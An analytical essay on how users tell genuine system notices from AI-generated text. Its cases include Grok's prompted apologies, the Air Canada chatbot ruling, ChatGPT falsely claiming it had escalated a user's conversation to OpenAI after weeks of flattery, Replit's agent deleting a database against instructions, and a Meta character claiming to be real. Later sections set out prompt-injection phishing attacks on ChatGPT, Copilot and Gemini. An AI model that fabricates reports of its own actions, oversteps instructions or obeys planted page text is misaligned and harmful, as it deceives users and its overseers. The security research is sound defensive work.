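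Apple brought news summaries back in iOS 26, in a test version in July 2025 and then in the public release that autumn. The new design addresses part of the criticism. News summaries are still in italics, but they now also have a permanent line reading "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", according to 9to5Mac's *Here’s what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26*. The first time the phone groups an app's news alerts, it asks whether the user wants to continue with summaries. People who turn the feature on also see a bright red warning, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*.

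The new line is close to what English wanted. A reader can see without explanation which publisher sent the alerts and which company's software summarised them. But only news summaries have the line, although some of the worst errors involved private messages. heise online mentions messages about a hard mountain hike that became a "suicide" in the summary. Apple seems to have decided where to put the line based more on who complained than on how much harm a mistake could do. If an iPhone condensed three alerts from a bank about a blocked card, no such line would tell the customer that the bank had not written the summary.

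The feature was still available in 2026. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27 includes instructions for choosing which notifications the phone summarises, but not for recognising a summary. Shortly before iOS 27 came out, Courier, which sells software for sending notifications, published a picture of several news alerts reduced to one italic line with the "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" label. This suggests that the design has not changed much, but the evidence is weak because the picture predates the release.

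Organisations have reason to care about these labels, because readers may blame the name they recognise. A 2025 report on AI assistants by the BBC and the EBU, an association of public broadcasters, cited BBC research in which 42% of UK adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. Press Gazette reported further results from a BBC survey of 2,000 people, in which 35% agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news, but only 23% said that news providers should carry responsibility for content associated with their name. The statements are so similar that the gap probably means many people had no settled view. Respondents were also imagining an error, and might react differently to a real one.

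### Two apologies from one account

The BBC did not write the summaries that appeared under its name, and a clearer label could have made that plain. The Grok case is more complicated because its account on the social network X has carried both the chatbot's replies and considered statements from the company behind it.

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. When people address it in a public post on X, it replies publicly from the Grok account. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages, some praising Hitler, and xAI froze the account on a Tuesday evening. That Saturday the company published a long apology from the same account. Gold reported for CNN, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, that xAI blamed a system update that had been active for 16 hours. The company quoted the instructions responsible, including one to reply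 "just like a human", and said it had removed the code. It let the chatbot start posting again when it published the explanation.

The July apology was a company statement, because xAI had decided to publish it and could be held to what it said. It does not matter much who drafted it or with what software. It was not a system statement, because no program had filled it in from a record.

At the end of December 2025, X users were asking Grok to make sexualised images of real people from their photographs, and some of the images were of children. After Grok posted a sexualised image of two young girls, a user asked it to write a "heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". The reply was addressed to "Dear Community" and signed "Grok". It expressed deep regret, mentioned a safeguard failure and a possible breach of US law, and said "xAI is reviewing to prevent future issues."

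Several newsrooms reported this as news about the company, and *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* collects their wording. Newsweek reported in a headline that Grok had apologised. Reuters attributed the explanation that lapses in safeguards had led to the images to Grok, and CNBC reported that Grok was "urgently fixing" the problem. When Reuters asked xAI itself for comment, it got the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies".

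Another user then asked for "a defiant non-apology". The new reply, also addressed to "Dear Community", dismissed the image as "just pixels" and told critics to log off. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) compares the two replies and adds that other users had the apology rewritten in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a comic character from *Star Wars*. Each reply showed only what a user had asked for, so neither was evidence of whether xAI felt remorse.

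Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology”* (2026) handled the question better than most. On 2 January it reported that a user's request had produced the apology and that xAI had not posted it. Its reporters tried to reach the company and checked the accounts of Grok, xAI, X Safety and Musk, but found no official acknowledgement. Even so, the article's first sentence said that Grok had "admitted" generating the images. Describing generated text this way is a hard habit to break, even for people who know where the text came from.

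The company's apology and the chatbot's were worded differently, but a careful reader could not have relied on wording alone to tell them apart. The July statement used "we" and gave a technical cause, while the New Year apology used "I" and referred to xAI as a separate party. But Futurism quotes another Grok reply from the same days, to a user who had been raising the problem, which began "We appreciate you raising this" and went on to say that "we" had identified the lapses and were urgently fixing them. CNBC's phrase matches this reply. The reply is more worrying than the New Year apology because the user seems to have been reporting a problem, not asking Grok to play a part. The model answered in the voice of a company's support team and described work that it had no apparent means of knowing about. ChatGPT has also falsely told a user that it had alerted OpenAI.

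Five days after the supposed admission, Techdirt found no sign that xAI was fixing anything. It cited a WIRED review that counted at least 90 images of women in swimwear or various states of undress in less than five minutes of Grok's public output. The first official response came from another account, X Safety, on 3 January, and its position was almost the opposite of the one in Grok's replies. According to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026), X Safety did not apologise for how Grok worked. It blamed the users who had asked for the images and threatened them with suspension and legal consequences.

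### What separate accounts would fix

An obvious remedy is to give the company and the chatbot separate accounts and never let either use the other's. A company account that no model can post to resembles the strip at the top of a browser window that web pages cannot draw on.

In January 2026, xAI already had its own account, but it had published a real statement through Grok's account six months earlier. Reporters therefore could not rule out that the apology on Grok's account came from the company, and Ars Technica had to find out how it had come about. If xAI had strictly kept its own statements off Grok's account, the account name alone would have shown that the apology was not a company statement, whatever it said.

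The rule would have helped ordinary readers less. Most of the headlines already correctly named Grok as the source, but *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* argues that when Reuters writes "Grok says", readers assume someone at xAI has identified the problem and is dealing with it. A separate company account does not prevent that misunderstanding, especially when the chatbot's reply mentions xAI and describes what the company is doing.

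Readers would also have to notice that the company's own account had posted nothing on the matter, which is as easy to miss as the missing company name in a browser. Anyone who opened the conversation on X could see that a user had requested a heartfelt apology, but when a journalist quoted only the reply, the article left out the best evidence of where it came from. Techdirt complained that most of the coverage never mentioned the request.

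Cryptography would not help much here either. If X had digitally signed every post from the Grok account, the July statement, the heartfelt apology and the defiant one would all have passed the check, because all three came from that account. X could add signed information about how each post was produced, such as "automatic reply to a user's request", and show it wherever the post appears. That information would stay with the post when users shared it within X, but would be lost if a journalist retyped the words.

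xAI could also change what the chatbot writes. It could instruct Grok to answer questions about the company's actions with a link to the company's account. Models do not follow instructions perfectly, so some invented promises would still get through, but there would be fewer of them for journalists to quote. None of these measures checks whether the company's own statements are true. In July, people outside xAI had only its word for what had gone wrong inside its system.

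### The airline and its chatbot

Techdirt and *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* both argue that a chatbot's text is not a corporate statement, partly because a chatbot has no awareness and so cannot apologise or admit anything. A company might welcome this view, because it could imply that the company is not responsible for what its chatbot writes. Air Canada made a similar argument before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and lost.

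The Civil Resolution Tribunal set out the facts in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that he could travel first and claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept such claims after travel. Moffatt also phoned the airline that day and learned that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way, but there was no evidence that anyone told him he could not claim it after travel. He bought two full-price tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for a refund within the week. Air Canada refused, though one of its representatives later conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

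Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

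The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was one click away. Rivers replied that it had not explained why the "Bereavement travel" page was inherently more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The two fares listed in the decision add up to C$1,640.36, but the calculation uses C$1,630.36, so Moffatt may have lost ten dollars to an arithmetic slip.)

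Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the conversation took place about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot's answer may well have been a reply that an employee had written in advance and nobody had updated. People often cite the case as an example of AI hallucination (a model inventing false information), as *Courts to Companies* (PYMNTS, 2026) does. The tribunal's reasoning would apply equally to a language model, because Rivers did not ask how the chatbot produced its words.

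This is consistent with what critics of the Grok coverage said, because treating a chatbot's text as evidence about an organisation is different from holding the organisation responsible for that text. Grok's apology was worthless as evidence of what xAI had decided or done, and the Air Canada chatbot's answer was equally poor evidence of the airline's policy. But a customer had relied on that answer, in a place where the airline had invited him to ask, so the tribunal could make the airline pay for the consequences without supposing that the chatbot understood anything.

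### Whether a label changes who pays

Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation. He had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that he reasonably relied on it, and that he lost money as a result. A speaker label could affect whether such reliance is reasonable, and perhaps also whether the company was negligent, if a court counts a clear label as part of taking care.

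A label that only identified the speaker would have made no difference. Both sides accepted, at least implicitly, that Moffatt had not been chatting with an employee, so he would have learned nothing new from a legally required notice that the chatbot was automated. The tribunal found it reasonable for him to believe the answer even though he knew it came from a chatbot. Giving the chatbot its own name and icon would not have helped the airline either, since it would still have been part of the website.

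It is less clear how the tribunal would treat a more specific warning. Rivers wrote that Moffatt had no reason to know that one section of the website was accurate and another was not. A notice beside every answer, such as "This assistant can be wrong about fares. Only the fares page is binding", would have given him a reason. But a company that relies on such a notice expects customers to double-check everything its assistant tells them, which the tribunal thought unreasonable. The decision also leaves open whether a contract could exclude liability. Air Canada's defence based on its terms failed for lack of evidence, because it never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant part.

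Later commentary has mostly built on *Moffatt*, although a small-claims decision does not bind other courts. PYMNTS wrote in July 2026 that companies' legal exposure began with the case, and that regulators and insurers were also making businesses pay for what chatbots invent. In October, three lawyers at a South African firm considered how the same dispute would be decided in their country (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*). No reported South African case had yet dealt with a chatbot, but the law there already covers negligent misrepresentation and misleading statements to consumers. The lawyers thought the company that deployed the chatbot would probably be liable, and that the risk might extend to AI systems run by its suppliers.

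They also expected that courts might refuse to make consumers distinguish "official" from "automated" information when both appear on a company's own platform. That reasoning depends partly on how hard the two are to tell apart, so a company that separated them clearly might weaken its customers' claims. Suppose the bank from the earlier example puts a verified mark on every balance it takes from the ledger, and its assistant then wrongly tells a customer that a transfer has no fee. The bank could argue that the missing mark should have warned her. A court that followed *Moffatt* might answer that the bank had provided the assistant to answer customers' questions. The court would also have to consider whether she noticed the missing mark, and the browser studies suggest that she probably did not.

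## ChatGPT's false claim that it had alerted OpenAI

In May 2025, Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT whether it had reported his conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT told him that it had, and described an internal review that did not exist. Brooks could not look this up anywhere, whereas Air Canada's real policy was one click away from its chatbot's answer.

Brooks, a 48-year-old in Ontario who had founded a recruiting business, had used ChatGPT for about two years to draft emails and find recipes. His lawyers quote many of the later messages in Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The trouble began when Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms. He then shared his own ideas about mathematics and physics, and ChatGPT called them revolutionary. It named his theory "chronoarithmics" and told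 him the theory could break the encryption that protects payments around the world.

Brooks asked ChatGPT more than 50 times over four weeks whether any of this was real. When he asked whether it was "stuck in some role playing loop", it answered no and told him, as evidence, that he had already cracked 1024-bit encryption keys. When he wanted proof that the theory worked, it told him it had run simulations and they had succeeded. It helped him write warnings to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police. When nobody replied, it told him that at least one security agency was probably watching him, though it had no way to observe any such surveillance.

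In *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, Nolan (2025) reported for Fortune that the conversation took up 300 hours. According to the complaint, those hours fell within 21 days, an average of more than 14 hours a day. Brooks finally described his discoveries to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which put the chance that they were real at close to zero. Gemini probably gave a more accurate answer because it had not spent three weeks agreeing with him.

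### The invented review

When Brooks confronted ChatGPT, it defended the discoveries at first, but after a long exchange it wrote a confession that included the words "That's on me." Brooks was worried about other users, so he asked it to alert OpenAI's Trust and Safety team.

In one exchange, ChatGPT told Brooks it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". In another, it said that distressed language like his "automatically triggers a critical internal system-level moderation flag", and that it had also triggered the flag manually. When Brooks demanded, "Prove to me you're self reporting", ChatGPT replied with what read like a status update. It claimed to have sent several critical flags to the Trust & Safety and Policy teams, and described the conversation as "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". It listed five grounds for the review,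 including psychological harm and "False technical validation", and said staff would go through the session manually.

This looks very much like a system statement because it has a severity grade, department names and a next step, but ChatGPT could have composed all of it from Brooks's messages and a general idea of how technology companies handle complaints. The passage his lawyers quote has no case number and no address where he could follow the review, which a real reporting system would normally supply. A case number would have been poor evidence of a real report, though, because ChatGPT could have made one up if he had asked.

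Gemini could not have settled this question as it had settled the mathematical one, because Google's chatbot cannot see OpenAI's records either.

### An expert who had to ask

Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI after four years, read the whole transcript with Brooks's permission and published an analysis in October 2025. He knew how OpenAI's systems worked and that ChatGPT could not alert the company to a conversation, but he told Fortune that it was "so convincing and so adamant" that he began to doubt himself. He asked OpenAI whether ChatGPT had gained this ability, and the company confirmed that it had not.

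In *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, Landymore reports Adler's explanation that ChatGPT cannot start a human review or find out whether OpenAI's automatic systems have flagged a conversation. Its promise to escalate was therefore false. Its claim about automatic flags was a guess, even if OpenAI's software had flagged something that evening.

Adler's doubt was reasonable. AI companies keep adding functions to their products, so a former employee's knowledge goes out of date, and users can't reliably tell from a chat window which actions the model can take. Adler could get an answer from his old employer, but Brooks had much more trouble reaching anyone.

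Brooks himself wrote to OpenAI's support address, offering full transcripts. According to the complaint, it took several emails to get past the automated replies. Landymore describes increasingly generic messages, including advice on changing the name ChatGPT used for him. A support agent eventually wrote that his experience "goes beyond typical hallucinations or errors" and revealed a critical failure in the company's safeguards. ChatGPT's invented report was faster, more specific and more official in tone than anything OpenAI sent, so a user judging by appearance would have trusted it over the real replies.

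The public evidence that OpenAI confirmed ChatGPT lacked this function comes from Adler, and Brooks's lawyers also cite him for it. OpenAI did not dispute his account when Fortune asked about his findings. A spokesperson replied that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved ChatGPT's responses to people in distress, such as by directing them to professional help and encouraging breaks in long sessions. The spokesperson did not mention ChatGPT's false claims to have alerted OpenAI, so the reply gives no reason to think OpenAI had fixed that problem.

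OpenAI did have software that could have flagged the conversation. Adler ran part of the transcript through classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, which OpenAI had developed with MIT and released publicly. In one conversation with more than 200 messages from ChatGPT, they flagged about 83% of the messages for validating Brooks too much and 91% for affirming that he was unique. Adler told Fortune that this signal was disconnected from the rest of OpenAI's safety process. If OpenAI had connected the classifiers to that process, they could have triggered a truthful warning to Brooks or a member of staff.

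### Why a model reports actions it never took

A model can act outside the conversation only by requesting a tool call, but it can generate text claiming to have acted without making any such request. If the application provides no tool for escalating a conversation, the model cannot escalate one, but it can still write "I've escalated this."

A model is also likely to produce those words because its training text includes many exchanges between customers and support staff, in which an employee who receives a serious complaint usually replies that they have passed it on. The employee has normally just done so through a ticketing system, but a model can learn the reply without having one.

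Models also have little reliable information about the software around them. Beyond its training, ChatGPT has only what the application sends it, including any details saved about the user. A moderation program can read the same conversation separately and send its results elsewhere. What a model learned about its own product in training may also be wrong, because much of the text it learned from describes earlier versions.

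Each reply then becomes part of the input for the next. By the time Brooks asked for proof, ChatGPT had already promised to escalate, and admitting that it could not would have contradicted the promise. Its training may have made this worse. In April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o, the model Brooks was using, "noticeably more sycophantic", or too ready to flatter and agree. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a user who demands proof is more likely to approve of a reply that seems to provide it. But OpenAI said it had withdrawn that update, and Brooks's delusions began the following month, so the update is at most part of the explanation. This explanation is inferred from how language models work, and nobody has traced these sentences to a cause.

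Brooks's lawyers call the replies lies, as do several journalists. Whether or not a chatbot can lie, its statement that it had filed a report was no evidence that a report existed.

A model with real tools can still make this mistake. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent (a model that carries out a task through a series of tool calls). The agent deleted his live database, although he had told it to change nothing, and then told him he could not get the data back. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said afterwards that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation, and that Replit would make it search the company's documents.

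Replit's agent made the opposite error to ChatGPT's invention of a function by denying one that existed. A customer who believes the denial may never try the button that would restore the data. Better documentation should help an agent describe a product's general features, but it cannot show whether a usable backup of one customer's database exists today. A program has to check the backup storage and display what it finds.

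### A report with a case number

According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, the company sends conversations to human reviewers when it detects a user who is planning to harm others. ChatGPT's story was close enough to this process to sound plausible to someone who had heard of it, but asking the chatbot to report itself does not start the process.

A genuine reporting function could begin with a button outside the message bubbles, where the model cannot write. When Brooks presses it, ordinary program code saves the conversation, the time and his reason for reporting in OpenAI's database, which assigns a case number. The renderer then fills in a sentence that a developer wrote in advance:

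> Report 48-2137 received 24 May 2025, 22:58. No one has read it yet.

A status page in Brooks's account settings reads the same record, so "No one has read it yet" changes only when an employee opens the case. That sentence is less comforting than ChatGPT's promise that OpenAI would take the matter seriously, but a program can check whether it is true. Brooks should be able to reach the page from the menu, without following a link in the conversation, because a model can write links too. If the database fails to save the report, there is no case number, and the code displays "Report not sent".

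The model should not relay any of this. If the software gave ChatGPT the record to pass on to Brooks, the model could change "received" to "under review", just as a model rewording a bank's message in a friendlier tone could describe a pending transfer as completed. Even accurate relaying would cause trouble in the long run, because users who got used to seeing real case numbers from the chatbot would have good reason to believe invented ones.

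People will still ask for a report in the chat, as Brooks did, because that is where they are typing. The model could respond by calling a tool that opens the report form, leaving the user to press "Send". The application could also detect phrases such as "report this" and display the button if the model does not. An unnecessary report button does little harm, unlike overly frequent browser warnings, which people learn to ignore. Without the form or button, Brooks would have had to notice that ChatGPT's reply came with no official receipt, and browser users rarely noticed a missing mark. OpenAI could have checked a log of tool calls and found no escalation.

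Case numbers would have let Brooks know that nobody had read his report, so he could have tried someone else sooner. They would not have made OpenAI act. Brooks's emails did reach the company, and most of the replies were useless to him.

### A true notice and a chatbot that denied it

Brooks had no system statement to compare with ChatGPT's claims, but a user of another chatbot did. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey who had lost some mental abilities after a stroke, had been exchanging romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a companion character created by Meta. Text at the top of the chat stated that AI generated the messages, but the character insisted that it was real, gave him an address in New York and invited him to visit. In March he hurried out to catch a train, fell, and died of his injuries three days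 later.

The notice was accurate, and the model could not change or delete it. But it appeared only at the top of the conversation, and the character's first few messages pushed it off the screen. After that, Wongbandue saw a friendly name and affectionate replies, some of which contradicted the notice. His daughter told Reuters that if the chatbot had not claimed to be real, he would probably not have believed a woman was waiting for him.

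Wongbandue's death shows that a notice can be impossible to forge and still fail to protect someone. It is only one case, though, and his stroke had made him especially vulnerable, so it cannot show how well such notices work for people in general. Meta could have kept the notice in view throughout the conversation and stopped the character from denying it. "Big sis Billie" is never a person, so a program could block any reply in which the character claims to be human before it reaches the screen, without consulting a database. Such a filter would miss some wordings, but it should catch "I'm real." Meta declined to tell Reuters why it let its chatbots tell users they were real people.

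A report button could fail in the same way. If OpenAI's software displayed "Report not sent" and ChatGPT then wrote that it had alerted the safety team by another route, a distressed user might well believe ChatGPT.

### What OpenAI wants its models to do

Adler advises AI companies to stop misleading users about what their products can do. Wilkins's *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* quotes him as writing that after Brooks tried to file a report, "ChatGPT makes a bunch of false promises". OpenAI could train its models to tell users that they cannot contact the company.

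OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), published five months after Brooks's conversation, sets out "the intended behavior for the models that power OpenAI's products". In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. A false claim to have alerted the company conflicts with that value, but models do not always behave as their makers intend.

Even if a model usually told the truth about its abilities, users could not tell from the wording of its output which statements to believe. "I can't report this conversation" would have been a correct answer to Brooks, while the answer Lemkin got, "I can't restore the database," was wrong.

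### The lawsuit

Brooks is seeking damages and a court order requiring safeguards. His lawyers argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT defectively and failed to warn people of the risks. The invented report is a small part of their case, which mostly concerns the weeks of flattery before it. Brooks sued in Los Angeles, but in February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped his case with 11 others against the company. Several of those were brought by families of people who had died. OpenAI supported grouping the cases, while two of the other plaintiffs opposed it. The court paused all 12 cases until a trial judge could take over. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* describes the cases as arising from GPT-4o.

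By August, the coordinated litigation also named Microsoft as a defendant, and the judge, Ethan Schulman, was still organising the plaintiffs' side. He appointed four lead lawyers, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee, and warned them to work together without undue disagreement, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). On 16 October, Tech Justice Law, one of the two organisations that filed Brooks's complaint, announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI in the same court.

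Brooks's lawyers sometimes treat ChatGPT's text as evidence about the company behind it, as journalists did with Grok's apology. ChatGPT had listed what Brooks went through, including skipped meals and calls to national security agencies, and in the complaint the lawyers cite this list as a sign that OpenAI was aware of his situation. But ChatGPT could have taken those details from the conversation and its saved memories. A court might decide that OpenAI knew about them because they were on its servers, but the list does not show that any employee had read those details. A few paragraphs later, the lawyers describe ChatGPT's account of a human review as made up.

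## Fake account alerts inside AI summaries

A stranger can write a false notice in advance and get a chatbot to deliver it, unlike ChatGPT's false report to Brooks, which nobody outside the conversation planned. On 29 May 2026, the security company Permiso published an attack of this kind on ChatGPT's web page summaries, which it named ChatGPhish. The user asks for a summary of an ordinary page and gets an accurate one, followed by what looks like a security alert about the user's own account, with a link to click.

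### From a web page to an alert

The attack in Permiso's *ChatGPhish* starts with a README, the introductory page of a software project, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The attacker adds a few lines disguised as formatting rules for the model. Under these rules, every answer must have two parts, a normal summary and a notice about the reader's account, and this format overrides any other instruction.

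The victim opens the page in Firefox and chooses "Summarize page", a command that works with several chatbots. According to Mozilla's *Access AI chatbots in Firefox*, the browser then sends the chatbot the page's content and title together with a prompt. The model receives the attacker's lines with the rest of the page and follows them. In Permiso's test, ChatGPT summarised the project correctly and then reported that someone had added a new device to the account, naming a browser and a city.

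The model writes links and images in Markdown, which marks up plain text with brackets and other punctuation. ChatGPT's renderer turned the attacker's Markdown into a working "Click here" link, styled like the rest of the answer, with no sign that the address came from the README. The accurate summary above the link probably makes it more convincing, because the reader can see that ChatGPT did what she asked.

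Permiso got the same result with a page on its own server, which ruled out a quirk of GitHub as the cause. The company does not blame Firefox, which only passes the page on, and expects other browsers with similar features to have the same problem. The report gives no success rate, so it is unclear how often the attack works.

### Two separate failures

The model followed instructions from a web page it was only supposed to summarise. The renderer then displayed the result like any other part of ChatGPT's answer. Andi Ahmeti, the Permiso researcher who found the problem, considers the display the more important failure. In TechNadu's *When Third-Party Content Appears Inside ChatGPT Responses, Trust Gets Transferred Unintentionally*, he calls it "a trust boundary problem" and argues that companies cannot solve it in the model alone.

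He has a good case. OpenAI acknowledges in *Elevated Risk labels*, its help page about features that connect to apps and the web, that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully deal with prompt injection. Training can make a model fall for planted instructions less often, but an attacker can keep rewording them and needs only one version that works.

Even a model that never obeyed outside text would sometimes have to repeat it, as happened with the false notice in the summary of the bank customer's inbox. A visible sign that the notice came from an email might have helped her, but better resistance to prompt injection would not have.

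The renderer is also much easier to control because it is ordinary code that applies the same rule to every link, regardless of the wording in a README. If it printed the source and destination beside each link, users would see that the link in the alert about a ChatGPT account came from a GitHub page and led to an unrelated domain.

It is less certain how much the display adds to the deception. Underhill (2026) reported in *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* that Ahmeti said he was struck most, in his earlier work on Microsoft's Copilot, by how much more convincing the attacker's text became inside the assistant's interface. That is plausible, since Chromium's developers found that people judge by what looks familiar, but Permiso's reports describe no test of whether users believe the alerts.

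### Why a QR code is harder to check

Some of the browser's defences still apply to a link in a chat window. The user can hover over it to see where it leads, and the browser or an employer's security software can block known dangerous addresses. If the link opens a fake login page, a password manager will not offer the saved password because the domain does not match.

In another version of the attack, Permiso replaced the link with the address of a QR code image, which ChatGPT fetched and displayed in its answer. The browser handles the QR code as a picture. It uses the address where the picture is stored, which in this test was on Amazon's cloud storage, but doesn't read the address encoded in the picture. When the user scans the code with a phone, the phone opens the page at the encoded address.

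Permiso correctly says this bypasses every desktop defence against bad addresses, but the phone has some checks of its own. Many phone cameras show the domain before opening it, and a password manager on the phone would detect a mismatched domain. However, an employer's filters often don't cover a personal phone, and someone who has just read that a stranger has access to their account may not check the domain.

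Each time the answer appears, loading the image also reveals the user's IP address, browser type and time of access to the attacker's server, before the user scans or clicks anything. The attacker can then tell that somebody has asked ChatGPT to summarise the page, and may be able to use this to prepare a more targeted attack.

OpenAI already had a check on automatic loading. According to its *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026), ChatGPT automatically loads an address only if OpenAI's web crawler has already found it on the public web. Otherwise, ChatGPT tries another site or shows a warning headed "Check this link is safe".

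Permiso does not explain why its images loaded anyway, so the two explanations here are guesses. The crawler may already have found the images' addresses in the public README. Alternatively, ChatGPT may have treated the attacker's addresses as ones the user had typed, because Firefox sends the page's content with the user's prompt. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, writes in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that, as he understands it, ChatGPT treats any address in the user's own message as safe. If the second explanation is right, the information about where the addresses came from was lost before ChatGPT received them.

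OpenAI designed the check for a different danger, in which a planted instruction makes the model add private details from the conversation to the end of a web address, so that they reach whoever runs the site. The link in a fake alert doesn't have to contain private details. OpenAI says the check does not guarantee that a site "won't try to socially engineer you", that is, manipulate you into doing something harmful.

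### Three classifications and no announced fix

Permiso reported the problem on 29 April 2026 through Bugcrowd, a service that handles vulnerability reports for OpenAI. The next day, OpenAI marked the report "Not Reproducible" because it lacked enough detail. Permiso sent a revised version on 1 May, with screenshots and more detailed instructions. The revised report was first marked "Not Applicable" and later marked as a duplicate of an existing report. On 7 May, Permiso asked to discuss the wider impact further, including the QR codes and the phishing. It published its findings on 29 May.

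If the last classification was correct, someone else had already reported the same problem. That earlier report would be the closest thing to independent confirmation, but it does not appear to be public, and no other team seems to have published a reproduction of ChatGPhish. Researchers at the security company Tenable separately showed that text planted in blog posts could lead ChatGPT to give users phishing links, according to ThreatCluster's *Researchers trick ChatGPT into prompt injecting itself*. OpenAI blocked some of Tenable's techniques, but others continued to work.

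Expert Insights asked OpenAI for comment on the Permiso research, but its article *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page* (2026), published on 1 June, included no reply. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had apparently not fixed the problem, based on Permiso's timeline rather than a new test. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a fix since then, but a company can change how its product displays links without telling anyone, so it is unclear whether the attack still works.

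eWeek advised people to avoid summaries of web pages, or at least to summarise only trusted websites. The second suggestion would not have helped in Permiso's first test, because GitHub is a trusted website where anyone can publish a README.

### Earlier attacks on Gemini and Copilot

The idea dates back to at least 2023, when researchers showed that a web page open in Microsoft's Edge browser could secretly make Bing Chat try to trick the user into revealing personal information. In *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*, Willison called it "a really clever attack".

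In 2025, 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI systems, showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Google's Gemini add a security warning to its summary of the message. The warning seemed to come from the system itself. This account of the finding comes from Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, which describes Permiso's own version of the attack for Microsoft Copilot in March 2026.

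The Copilot attack also began with an email. An attacker can use ordinary web formatting to make the added instructions hard for a person to see but still readable by the model. Permiso tried three ways of getting a summary, all called Copilot, and got different results. The "Summarize" button in Outlook, Microsoft's email program, sometimes refused to summarise a suspicious message. The Copilot chat panel beside the message was usually more cautious, but followed the attacker's instructions in some email clients. Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, was the most likely to add the attacker's text to a normal summary. Short, obvious instructions set off Copilot's defences, but surrounding them with a longer, more natural email sometimes got them through.

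An employee who had seen Copilot refuse a suspicious email in Outlook might reasonably have concluded from a clean-looking summary in Teams that the message was safe. Some participants in the 2007 browser study made a similar mistake when the phishing filter showed no warning.

Microsoft handled the report very differently from OpenAI. It received the report on 23 January and reproduced the attack within five days. It found that how some of its programs displayed content and handled links was part of the cause, which supports Ahmeti's view that the display matters. It had finished updating the affected products by 11 March, 47 days after the report. The next day it published an official vulnerability notice crediting Ahmeti.

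The difference may be partly because the Copilot attack could also expose private data. In one test, Copilot looked up the user's recent Teams messages and put material from them into the attacker's link, so a click could have sent it to the attacker. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950* (2026) lists the flaw's severity as 7.1 out of 10, with a high effect on confidentiality and a low effect on integrity, which covers tampering with information. The score therefore mostly reflects stolen data. A false alert that only persuades someone to click is harder to rate on such a scale, which may be one reason OpenAI first called Permiso's revised report "Not Applicable".

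### Demonstrations and real attacks

The Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT findings all came from researchers' demonstrations, and there seems to be no documented case of anyone losing money or a password to a fake alert in an AI summary. The Hacker News (2026) describes the ChatGPhish scenario as hypothetical. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that no attack has happened, because victims may never connect a stolen password with a link in a summary they read a week earlier, and normally only they and the company can see the conversation.

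Criminals have already used ChatGPT's real website to display false messages in other ways. In one campaign, people who searched for ChatGPT followed Google advertisements to a shared conversation on chatgpt.com. The conversation showed a notice that the web version was temporarily unavailable and offered a desktop application, which was malware. Azerbaijan's government computer emergency team described the campaign in *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected*.

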